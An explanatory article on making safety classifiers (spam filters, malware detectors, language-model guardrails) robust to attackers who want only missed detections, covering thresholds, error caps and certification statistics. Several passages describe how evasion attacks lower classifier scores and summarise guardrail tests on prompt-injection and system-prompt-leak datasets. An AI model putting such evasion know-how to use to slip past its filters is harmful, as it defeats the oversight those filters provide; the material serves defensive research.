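# Directional robustness of safety classifiers when attackers seek only one kind of error

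## What does it mean for a classifier to be attacked in only one direction?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful ones, which it blocks or sends to a reviewer, and benign ones, which it lets through. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, and the filters that AI companies put around language models to stop them from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. Nearly everyone who attacks these classifiers tries to get harmful inputs classified as benign. Spammers, for example, disguise spam as ordinary mail, and hardly anyone does the reverse. Asymmetric, or directional, robustness is the ability to withstand these one-sided attacks. It is a weaker requirement than general robustness, but it makes sense only together with a limit on false alarms.

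### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An email filter usually gives each message a score that is higher the more the message looks like spam, and flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A false negative is a spam message that the filter passes, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it passes. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate mail that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, and lowering it does the reverse. The filter's operating point is the pair of rates that a chosen threshold produces.

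In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a spam filter on real mail, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up a contribution from each word according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. They set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam. A higher penalty means a higher threshold for blocking. With the lowest penalty, the filter missed 94 spam messages (19.5%) and blocked 2 legitimate ones (0.08%). With the highest, it missed 165 (34.3%) and blocked 1 (0.04%).

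The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of spam caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A filter that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between them, and a good filter's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because it catches most of the spam before it starts to block much legitimate mail. A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. This summary can mislead for a working email filter because it includes performance at false positive rates such as 20%, which is of no use to an operator who tolerates blocking only one legitimate message in a thousand.

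### Evasion, and who wants what

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a harmful input so that the classifier passes it while it still does its harm. The attacker works on a finished classifier, "without having influence over the training data", as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, specifies. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. Starting from a malicious item x₀, the attacker looks for the item x that

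> minimises s(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where s is the classifier's score, d measures how much the attacker has changed, and d_max is the most the attacker can afford to change. For spam, d might count altered words, and d_max would be the point past which the message no longer gets its pitch across. The attacker drives the score as low as it will go, rather than stopping just under the threshold, because the defender could undo a narrow escape by nudging the threshold.

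In the simplest attack that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message but could not change the original text. The best words to add are those most typical of legitimate mail, since each one lowers the message's total spam score.

| Penalty for blocking legitimate mail | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) | Spam missed, unaltered (of 481) | Spam missed, words added (of 481) |
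| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 94 | 481 |
| 100 | 1 | 124 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 165 | 481 |

In the simulated attack, every spam message got past the filter at all three thresholds. The false positive rates didn't change because the legitimate mail was unaltered. Under a one-sided attack, each threshold keeps its false positive rate but catches less spam, so its point on an ROC plot moves straight down. The spammer knew everything about the filter, and the filter in this comparison didn't adapt, so total failure is the pessimistic end of what an operator should expect. But the technique was realistic, since spammers had already been beating naive Bayes filters by inserting innocent words.

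Dalvi and colleagues define an attacker who can alter only malicious messages, benefits when one gets through, and is unaffected by what happens to legitimate mail. Whether this one-sided threat model fits a given filter depends on who controls the harmful inputs and who benefits from each kind of error.

The assumption that attackers seek only one kind of error fits email closely. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a phisher, who controls every word of the message and only ever wants the verdict "not spam". A malware author has less freedom, because the altered file must still work, but *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes malware authors as always wanting the detector to call the file benign. Someone who files a false insurance claim fills in the form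 and wants the money, and a flagged claim pays nothing. The research paper behind Pfrommer's article, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), lists insurance claims and financial fraud alongside hate speech removal and the detection of social media bots.

The attacker of a language model is usually one user among a great many harmless ones. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that users have little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, since they would only get a refusal. They therefore prove guarantees only for harmful prompts, and for safe prompts they measure how many their filter flags by mistake.

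Benign users sometimes adapt too. A shop whose newsletters keep landing in spam folders will reword them. Like the spammer, the shop wants its mail delivered, so its edits lower its spam scores and reduce false positives. A false positive rate measured on unaltered benign mail is therefore, if anything, too high.

The security literature has names for the two directions. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call an attack that works through false negatives an integrity attack, and one that denies service, usually through false positives, an availability attack. Their example of an availability attack is a merchant who wants a competitor's web traffic blocked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still uses these terms and lists evasion of predictive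 models under integrity violations, not availability violations.

### Directional robustness, stated exactly

Let the filter flag an input x when its score s(x) exceeds the threshold t. Let A(x) be the set of all the things an attacker can turn a harmful input x into while keeping it harmful, including x itself. For the spammer above, A(x) holds every message that results from adding up to 20 words to x. The attacker wins if any member of A(x) scores at or below the threshold, so the attacked false negative rate is

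> FNR_A(t) = Pr( the lowest score in A(x) is ≤ t | x is harmful )

and the clean false positive rate, "clean" meaning that nobody has tampered with the inputs, is

> FPR(t) = Pr( s(x) > t | x is benign ).

A classifier is directionally robust at levels α and β if a single threshold t gives both FPR(t) ≤ α and FNR_A(t) ≤ β, where FNR_A is the false negative rate under attack. The naive Bayes filter had a clean false positive rate of 0.08%, which satisfies α = 0.1%, but its false negative rate under attack was 100%, so it fails for any β below 100%.

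Biggio and colleagues measured these two quantities on malicious PDF files. They held the false positive rate at 0.5% and let the attacker add between 0 and 50 keywords to each file. Against linear support vector machines, which score a file by a weighted sum of its features, five to ten added keywords were nearly always enough to evade detection. The effect on false negatives is large enough to trust. The false positive cap is less reliable because each test set held 500 files, about half of them benign, so a rate of 0.5% is roughly one file.

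Most research on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model) has aimed at something stronger. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, set out the standard training objective before departing from it:

> minimise over θ the sum, over all training examples i, of max { L( f_θ(x_i + Δ), y_i ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is a penalty for predicting anything other than the true label y_i, and Δ is any perturbation no larger than ε. The maximum applies to examples of every class. For an email filter, this adds a third requirement to the two above, that no small change to a legitimate message may cause the filter to flag it.

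That third requirement is hard to meet. Suppose an attacker can replace any ten words, and a scam and a genuine bank notice of equal length differ in fifteen. Then some message lies within ten words of both. A filter with two-sided robustness would have to flag that message, since it could be the scam in disguise, and also pass it, since it could be an altered bank notice. A directionally robust filter can flag it, which causes a false alarm only when a legitimate sender writes that message. Its requirements conflict only if the genuine notice itself lies within ten words of a scam. Two-sided robustness therefore needs the classes to be more than twice the attacker's reach apart, while directional robustness needs them to be more than once that reach apart. Zhang and Evans argue that, on some definitions, protecting every class against every change amounts to requiring a perfect classifier.

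### Why the cap is indispensable

Directional robustness needs a cap on false positives, because without one a filter can achieve it by flagging every message. Such a filter has an attacked false negative rate of zero against any attacker. On the linguistics list, it would stop all 481 spam messages, but also all 2,412 legitimate ones. Two-sided robustness needs no separate cap, because a filter that gets benign inputs wrong already fails the test. Pfrommer and colleagues note the same problem with certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated set can flip a decision. As they shift their threshold towards flagging everything, the radius within which each harmful input provably stays flagged grows to infinity, and accuracy on benign inputs falls to zero.

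Nobody would deploy that filter, but a milder version of the same change can look like an improvement. Suppose no attacker can lower a message's score by more than some amount D. If an operator lowers the threshold from t to t − D, the attacked false negative rate will be no higher than the clean false negative rate was at t. The scoring is no better than before, and every legitimate message that scored between t − D and t is now a false positive. A fall in the attacked false negative rate is therefore evidence of a more robust classifier only if the clean false positive rate has not risen.

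*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs of filter for Anthropic's language models. So that neither design could do better just by refusing more, the researchers first set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then had people try to break both.

A cap is also of little use unless we specify which benign inputs it covers. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of that system, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. They would meet a 2% cap on the MMLU questions but far exceed it on the GPQA ones.

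### Which error is costly, and which error someone wants

Attack asymmetry, which concerns the error somebody is trying to cause, is easy to confuse with cost asymmetry, which concerns the error that does more damage. Zhang and Evans switch from the first to the second within a paragraph. They argue that only certain misclassifications are valuable to an attacker, then give as their example that calling a malicious program benign has worse consequences than the reverse.

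In malware detection, confusing the two asymmetries does no harm, because the more harmful error is also the one attackers want. The same is true of a filter that guards a language model against questions about chemical or biological weapons. Attackers want a miss, which might help someone build a weapon, whereas a false alarm annoys a chemistry student. Even so, the limit on false alarms has to be tight, because harmless users greatly outnumber the rest. Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier system was less deployable because it refused 0.38% of production traffic and because of the computation it required. Their own system refuses 0.05%, which reduces refusals per million exchanges from 3,800 to 500, most of them presumably of people with innocent questions.

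Spam filtering is the opposite case, because the attacker wants false negatives while the operator mainly fears false positives. Dalvi and colleagues call a single spam message in the inbox "a relatively insignificant event" and the loss of a legitimate one potentially disastrous. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which compares two filtering methods, treats one blocked legitimate message as equal to 999 missed spam messages where users would find losing legitimate mail unacceptable, and uses ratios of 9 and 1 for milder arrangements. A high ratio pushes the threshold up, which shortens the distance a spammer has to move a message's score. It also means the operator can't simply lower the threshold to absorb an attack, so the filter's robustness must come from a score that is hard to lower by disguising the message.

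One kind of error can be worse than the other even without an attacker. In another of Zhang and Evans's examples, missing a rare cancerous lesion is far worse than a false alarm, but nobody alters the scan to hide the lesion. Researchers developed cost-sensitive learning for such problems. It weights the more damaging error more heavily in training but does not change the inputs, as an attacker does. Standard cost-sensitive classifiers proved ineffective when Zhang and Evans tested them against adversarial perturbations.

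## How should the threshold be set when one error matters more than the other?

When nobody is tampering with the inputs, an operator can set the threshold by giving each kind of error a weight and minimising the expected weighted total, or by capping the rate of one error and then making the other as rare as possible. An operator who knew exactly how harmful and benign inputs were distributed could reach the same threshold either way. In practice the methods differ, because the best threshold under fixed weights depends on how common harmful inputs are, and because operators have to estimate error rates from limited samples.

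### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose a filter gives an input a probability p of being harmful. Flagging the input is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) · c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of passing it is p · c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when (1 − p) · c_FP ≤ p · c_FN, which rearranges to

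> flag when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a slightly more general form that also lets correct decisions have costs. If both errors are equally bad, the filter should flag any input that is more likely harmful than not. If a false negative is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should flag even an input that is 99% likely to be innocent. In the strictest setting of the spam research described earlier, losing one legitimate message is as bad as missing 999 spam messages, so the cut-off is 99.9%.

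Costs can also vary from one input to the next. Elkan considers a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, since it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud reaches 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches 3.8%. By the same reasoning, a language model's filter should have a lower threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about picking locks.

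The rule depends on accurate probabilities and costs. Naive Bayes filters, like the one Dalvi and colleagues attacked, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank inputs in the right order. Elkan therefore recommends finding the cut-off for such a filter by experiment.

Costs are harder to determine. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) write in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning them is sometimes difficult or even immoral, as when one of the errors is telling a seriously ill patient that nothing is wrong. People make mistakes even when the costs are monetary. Elkan describes a well-known dataset of loan applicants in which refusing a good customer has a higher cost than refusing a bad one, though the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. One workaround Feng and colleagues mention is to weight the errors in inverse proportion to class size. This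 counts a one-point rise in the false positive rate the same as a one-point rise in the false negative rate, which few safety teams would choose deliberately.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

With a cap, nobody has to name costs. The operator decides, say, that the filter may flag at most 0.1% of benign inputs, and looks for the filter that catches the most harmful ones within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the equivalent problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. Their solution uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how often an input like x turns up among harmful inputs and among benign ones:

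> L(x) = f_harmful(x) / f_benign(x).

The Neyman-Pearson lemma says that, among all classifiers with a false positive rate of at most α, none has a lower false negative rate than the one that flags x when L(x) > C, where C is the constant that makes the false positive rate exactly α. (If many inputs share the same ratio, hitting α exactly may take a coin toss on those inputs.)

The classifier may flag at most a share α of all benign inputs. Flagging a group of similar inputs uses up part of that limit, equal to the group's share of all benign inputs, and catches the group's share of all harmful inputs. L(x) is the harmful share divided by the benign share, so the best plan is to flag the groups with the highest ratios first and stop when the limit is reached.

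The Neyman-Pearson lemma was not used in classification until 2002, according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021). The later literature can be confusing because statisticians call the capped error "type I" and the other "type II", regardless of which one is the false positive. In *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020), a type I error in spam filtering is a blocked legitimate message, which is a false positive. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021), which considers cancer diagnosis and cybersecurity, the type I error rate is the false negative rate.

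A safety team can set the threshold to cap either error rate. Cunningham and colleagues effectively capped false positives by setting both of their filters to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. A team worried about catastrophic misuse might prefer to cap false negatives. Either way, the uncapped error rate can be very high. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Capping false positives at 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, and the filter misses 63% of harmful inputs. Capping false negatives at 1% instead puts it at −0.33, and the filter flags 63% of benign inputs. Lowering both error rates requires a score that separates the classes better.

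### How the prevalence of harm enters

Bayes' rule links the two methods. If π is the prevalence of harm, meaning the share of all inputs that are harmful, then p/(1 − p) = L(x) · π/(1 − π). Substituting this into the cost rule gives

> flag when L(x) ≥ (c_FP / c_FN) · (1 − π)/π.

So the cost rule also flags every input whose likelihood ratio is high enough, and each cap corresponds to some ratio of costs. But π appears in the cost rule's constant and not in the lemma's, because each error rate is a share of one class and doesn't depend on the size of the other.

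The difference is large when harmful inputs are rare. The table uses the two bell curves above and assumes a false negative is 1,000 times as costly as a false positive. Its last column gives the cost ratio at which the cost rule would set the same threshold as a 1% cap on false positives.

| Harmful share of inputs | Threshold under the cost rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | Cost ratio implied by a 1% cap |
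| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 0.0004% | 99.3% | 70,000 |

Under the 1% cap, the threshold would be 2.33 in every row, with a false negative rate of 63%.

The last row follows from the stated costs, though it looks absurd for a safety filter. In a million inputs, one of them harmful, a threshold of 2.33 would flag about 10,000 benign inputs and have a 37% chance of catching the harmful one. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, that chance justifies only 370 of them. An operator who really knows the costs and the prevalence should therefore adjust the threshold to fit them.

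Safety teams seldom know the prevalence of harmful inputs because the ones that get through go uncounted, and the prevalence can change from week to week. A cap keeps the error rates steady through such changes, but a team with a fixed 1% cap could be treating a miss as 7 times as bad as a false alarm or 70,000 times as bad, depending on the prevalence.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best classifier under a cap on one type of error stays the same when someone removes or adds examples of either class, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The paper's test data were 4,579 posts about strikes from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform where censors delete many posts about real strikes. Five standard methods, trained to minimise total errors, missed between 67% and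 100% of the posts about real strikes. With a 20% cap on such misses, the same methods missed between 15% and 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the cap's benefit, because standard methods with a heavier weight on misses would also have missed fewer.

### Meeting a cap with a limited sample

The lemma assumes that the operator knows both distributions exactly, but a real operator has only a trained score and some labelled examples. If the operator chooses the threshold that exactly 5% of the benign examples exceed, the true false positive rate can still be above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets drawn from the same two bell curves. Each dataset had 1,000 points, half of them benign on average. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept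 the true false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the error over five subsets of the data, did no better.

The top 5% of a sample is about equally likely to start a little above or a little below the point where the top 5% of the population starts. If the threshold is set so that 25 of 500 benign examples exceed it, there is about a 55% chance that more than 5% of all benign inputs will exceed it.

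Tuning costs until the measured error falls within the cap has the same flaw. Li and colleagues trained classifiers at many cost ratios. Among those with a measured type I error of at most 10%, they kept the one trained with the lowest cost on type I errors. They repeated this 200 times for each of twelve combinations of training method and data distribution. The true error exceeded the 10% cap in 19.5% to 82.5% of runs for nine combinations, and never for the other three. Operators therefore cannot rely on the theoretical one-to-one correspondence between costs and caps to find a cost that will keep a trained classifier under a given cap.

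Using the same data to train the score and to set the threshold adds a further bias. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) shows that a linear classifier built this way misses its target on average, because training fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in future data. Huang also points out that no learning procedure that converges on the best classifier can guarantee meeting the cap with a finite sample. An operator can ask for the cap to hold on average or with some high probability, such as 95%. Asking for high probability gives more assurance about any one filter but leads to more errors of the uncapped kind.

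Tong and colleagues designed their "umbrella algorithm" to meet the second request with any classifier that produces a score. It works as follows for a cap of α on false positives.

1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves. Train the classifier on one half together with all the harmful examples.
2. Score the n benign examples in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T(1) to T(n).
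3. For each rank k, calculate v(k), the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α:

> v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j)

4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of breaking the cap, and flag every input that scores above T(k).

The formula in the third step bounds the probability that the chosen threshold T(k) breaks the cap. Let q be the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of all benign inputs exceed. T(k) breaks the cap only if it lies below q, which requires at least k of the n held-out scores to lie below q. Each score lies below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the probability that at least k do is the binomial sum v(k).

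With 500 held-out examples and α and δ both at 5%, the algorithm picks the 484th score as the threshold. Sixteen held-out examples lie above it instead of 25, so the measured false positive rate is 3.2%, which leaves a safety margin of 1.8 percentage points below the cap. To cap false negatives instead, the operator holds out harmful examples and applies the same argument to their lowest scores. The argument holds for any score distribution and any classifier, but a useless classifier that meets a false positive cap will miss nearly all harmful examples.

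### How many examples a cap requires

The highest threshold the algorithm can choose is the top held-out score. Even this breaks the cap if all n scores happen to fall below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. Requiring that probability to be at most δ gives the smallest workable sample:

> n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 5% cap needs 59 held-out examples, a 1% cap needs 299, and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. For a small cap α, the number needed is about 3/α.

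These are bare minimums, and an operator who collects more benign examples can catch more attacks. With 2,995 examples, the threshold has to sit at the highest score among them. On average, only about 0.03% of benign inputs will exceed it, a third of what the cap allows, so the filter misses harmful inputs that a lower threshold would have caught. With 100,000 examples, 83 of them can exceed the threshold, which uses most of the allowance.

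Benign examples are usually easy to collect for a filter with heavy traffic, but harmful ones are scarcer, so a tight cap on false negatives is much harder to certify. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, illustrate the problem with a lung cancer dataset that includes only 31 patients with mesothelioma, the rarer of its two cancers. A 5% cap on missed mesotheliomas needs 59 held-out mesothelioma patients, nearly twice as many as the dataset contains. They show that a smaller sample is enough if the data in each class follow bell curves with the same spread. The threshold then depends on the assumed shape of the curve's tail, where a small sample has few or no examples to test that assumption.

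Wrong labels in the held-out data can make the threshold much stricter than necessary. Yao and colleagues simulated a capped class in which 15% of the examples really belonged to the other class, and the umbrella algorithm kept the true error far below the 5% cap. With the bell curves used above, the contaminated data raise the threshold from 1.65 to about 2.52, which lowers the capped error to 0.6% but raises the other error from 36% to 70%. A sample of supposedly benign user traffic can easily contain some undetected attacks, and under a 0.1% cap, one high-scoring attack per thousand conversations uses up the whole allowance. Yao and colleagues devised a correction, but it needs an estimate of the contamination rate that is certain not to exceed the true rate, and the guarantee failed when they used ordinary estimates instead.

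### Certifying a filter that has no score

Some filters have no threshold to adjust. A common guardrail for language-model products is a second, general-purpose language model whose system prompt (its standing instructions) tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW for each input. Many such models do not expose the probabilities behind their answers. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the prompt instead. The method searches for the prompt that allows the most benign inputs while keeping the share of missed attacks within a set limit.

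To check the cap, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an error rate. If a prompt misses k of m held-out attacks, the bound is the true miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have only a small probability β. If k is zero, the bound is 1 − β^(1/m), so a prompt that misses none of 59 attacks has a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The umbrella algorithm applies the same arithmetic to a ranked list of scores.

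The simpler method from Jawad and colleagues, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and uses a separate certification set to calculate an upper bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks. It discards every prompt whose bound exceeds the cap and picks the remaining prompt that passes the most benign inputs. Testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by luck, so CPS divides the overall 10% risk of failure by 20 and allows each prompt only 0.5%. Under this stricter test, a prompt can be certified for a 10% cap only if it misses at most 67 of 903 attacks (7.4%) or 5 of 149 (3.4%), where 903 and 149 are the numbers of attacks in two of the certification sets they used.

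CPS returns nothing if none of its 20 prompts qualifies. The other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model loosens the best certified prompt so that it blocks fewer benign inputs, and tightens a promising uncertified one so that it misses fewer attacks. Since each rewrite depends on earlier results, the prompts could gradually overfit to the certification set, which would invalidate the bounds. CRISP guards against this by limiting how much information from that set reaches the search. The search receives either only a confirmation that the bound from the training data was cautious enough, or a rounded error rate that uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

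Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. BIPIA contains documents, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack the model that reads them. Deepset contains user messages, some of which try to override the model's instructions directly. The other two contain model replies that may leak a confidential system prompt or disclose private information. The table gives the results on BIPIA and Deepset with GPT-5.4-mini, the newer of two judge models. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed, then the share of benign inputs blocked, on test data not used in the search.

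| Cap on missed attacks | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | no prompt certified | 1% / 22% | no prompt certified | 4% / 6% |
| 20% | no prompt certified | 14% / 15% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 1% |
| 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% | 15% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on the test data, including the prompts for the older judge, GPT-4o-mini, and for the two datasets of model replies, where the cap was 30%. CRISP found a certifiable prompt for all twelve combinations of judge, cap and prompt-injection dataset, while CPS found one for eight of them. CRISP's prompts were not always better. With GPT-4o-mini and a 10% cap on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of benign documents and CPS's blocked 16%.

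CRISP's guarantee is supposed to hold at least 90% of the time, which a single test set cannot confirm, so Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and reran CRISP on each draw. It certified a prompt in 49 draws when the miss rate was capped at 20%, and in all 50 when the cap was 30%. None of those prompts exceeded its cap on the test data. Miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half of what the caps allowed, so the method is cautious and probably blocks more benign inputs than it needs to.

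These operating points are far from those of a deployed chatbot filter. Caps of 10% to 30% on missed attacks are loose, and blocking 22% of benign documents would be intolerable in most products. Cunningham and colleagues' system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, though the inputs are too different for a direct comparison. CPS and CRISP also cap only missed attacks. A directionally robust filter has to cap both errors at once, a problem Jawad and colleagues leave open.

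### The assumption behind the guarantees

All of these guarantees assume that the held-out examples and the future inputs of the capped class are independent draws from the same distribution. They still hold if only prevalence changes, as Xia and colleagues proved, but a change in the distribution of inputs within the capped class can void them. Jawad and colleagues list a new mix of attacks, a new population of users and a new judge model as changes that could invalidate their certificates.

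Samples can fail to be independent even when the traffic doesn't change. A thousand conversations from ten heavy users carry much less information than a thousand from different people, but the formula for n treats them the same. An operator can reduce this problem by sampling one conversation per user, and can keep a cap on false positives up to date by sampling new benign traffic every week. A cap on false negatives is harder to maintain because it depends on harmful inputs continuing to resemble the held-out ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to change their inputs.

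## What happens to the threshold once attackers respond to it?

As long as attackers alter only harmful inputs, a limit on false positives holds even if they know the exact threshold, but a limit on false negatives estimated from past attacks does not. Lowering the threshold catches some of the altered inputs but also causes more false positives. When attackers can manipulate some features more easily than others, changing how the score is computed can help more than moving the threshold.

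### Which guarantees survive an attack

The umbrella algorithm's cap on false positives depends only on benign scores, so attackers can rewrite all of their inputs without affecting it.

A cap on false negatives has no such protection, because attackers choose their next inputs after the operator sets the threshold, and often in response to it. Collecting more old examples doesn't help, because a million old spam messages only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate on old spam.

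The operator can partly repair the threshold if they can specify everything an attacker could do to an input x, which is the set A(x) defined earlier. They replace the score of each held-out harmful input x with the lowest score in A(x) and set the threshold from these lowest scores. This caps the attacked false negative rate for any attacker confined to A(x), as long as the inputs attackers start from still come from the old distribution. But the lowest score is often hard to compute, and attackers may not stay within the set. A spammer who can't get past the filter by adding 20 words may put the text in an image instead.

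### How far to move the threshold

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for benign inputs and mean 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs and misses 25% of harmful ones. Now suppose attackers learn to lower the score of any harmful input by 1.

| Situation | Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
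| No attack | 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| Harmful scores lowered by 1, same threshold | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| Harmful scores lowered by 1, old miss rate restored | 1.33 | 9.2% | 25% |
| Harmful scores lowered by 1, costs minimised again | 2.24 | 1.3% | 59% |
| Benign scores also raised by 1, 1% cap kept under attack | 3.33 | 1% | 91% |

With a million benign inputs a day, restoring the old miss rate would raise false positives from 10,000 to 92,000.

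The fourth row is for an operator who chose 2.33 to minimise expected loss. Inputs at that score were about 12 times as common among harmful inputs as among benign ones, so 12 must have been the ratio at which flagging became worthwhile. After the attack, inputs reach that ratio at a score of 2.24, so the operator should lower the threshold only slightly and accept most of the extra misses. If the required ratio is above about 20, as it may be when harm is very rare, the best threshold rises. This is because the attack makes harmful inputs rarer at scores above 2.5, so a flag there is more likely to be a false positive than before.

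The last row shows the effect of dropping the one-sided threat model. If someone could also push benign scores up by 1, the operator would need a threshold of 3.33 to keep false positives at 1%, and would miss 91% of harmful inputs instead of 63%.

### When a new threshold is not enough

Suppose a filter measures two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Both average 0 for benign inputs and 2 for harmful ones. If nobody interferes, the best score is the sum of the two, which misses 31% of harmful inputs at a 1% false positive rate. Now suppose attackers can lower the first feature by up to 2 but cannot change the second. In spam filtering, the first might be the message's wording and the second the reputation of the server that sent it.

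The equal-weight score has a miss rate of 82% under attack. A filter that ignores the first feature has a miss rate of 63%, with or without an attack. The operator could lower the equal-weight score's miss rate under attack to 63% by moving its threshold, but the false positive rate would then be 4.1%.

No classifier can miss fewer than 63% of harmful inputs here at a 1% false positive rate. Attackers can subtract 2 from the first feature of every harmful input, which gives that feature the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best remaining classifier puts a threshold on the second feature, and it misses 63% of harmful inputs.

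If the attackers could lower the first feature by only 1, the best score would give it half the weight of the second, and the filter would miss 54%. Each feature should be weighted in proportion to the gap between the classes that remains after the attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove a similar rule for linear classifiers when an attacker can shift every feature of either class. Their rule drops a feature once the attacker can shift it by half the gap, because the attacker can then move both classes to the midpoint. A one-sided attacker shifts only one class, so it has to cover the whole gap to make a feature useless.

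Dropping the first feature raises the filter's miss rate from 31% to 63% if there is no attack. The second feature alone is the better of these two scores only if attackers alter more than about five in eight harmful inputs. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) propose a compromise in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*. For each class, their method finds the perturbation within the attacker's reach that would best explain the input, then picks the class with the better explanation.

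They study attackers who can perturb both classes, but the method adapts easily to the one-sided example if we allow a perturbation only when explaining the input as harmful. A high value of the first feature is then evidence of harm, while a value below 0 is not evidence either way, because an attacker could have produced it.

| Score, at a 1% false positive rate | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
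| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 31% | 82% |
| Second feature alone | 63% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio with estimated perturbation | 35% | 68% |

The compromise scores about 5 points below the best score in each column. Puranik and colleagues found the same pattern in their setting. Their test came close to the worst-case optimum under a full-strength attack and did better than the worst-case design under weaker attacks.

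### Designing for the worst case

The proof that 63% is the limit worked by finding the attack that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart, and then the best classifier against that attack. Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) founded a branch of statistics on this idea. It assumes that the true distribution of each class lies somewhere in a neighbourhood of an idealised one. Statisticians call the hardest pair to tell apart, one from each neighbourhood, the least favourable distributions. According to the survey *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), under mild assumptions, designing a worst-case test only requires finding that pair.

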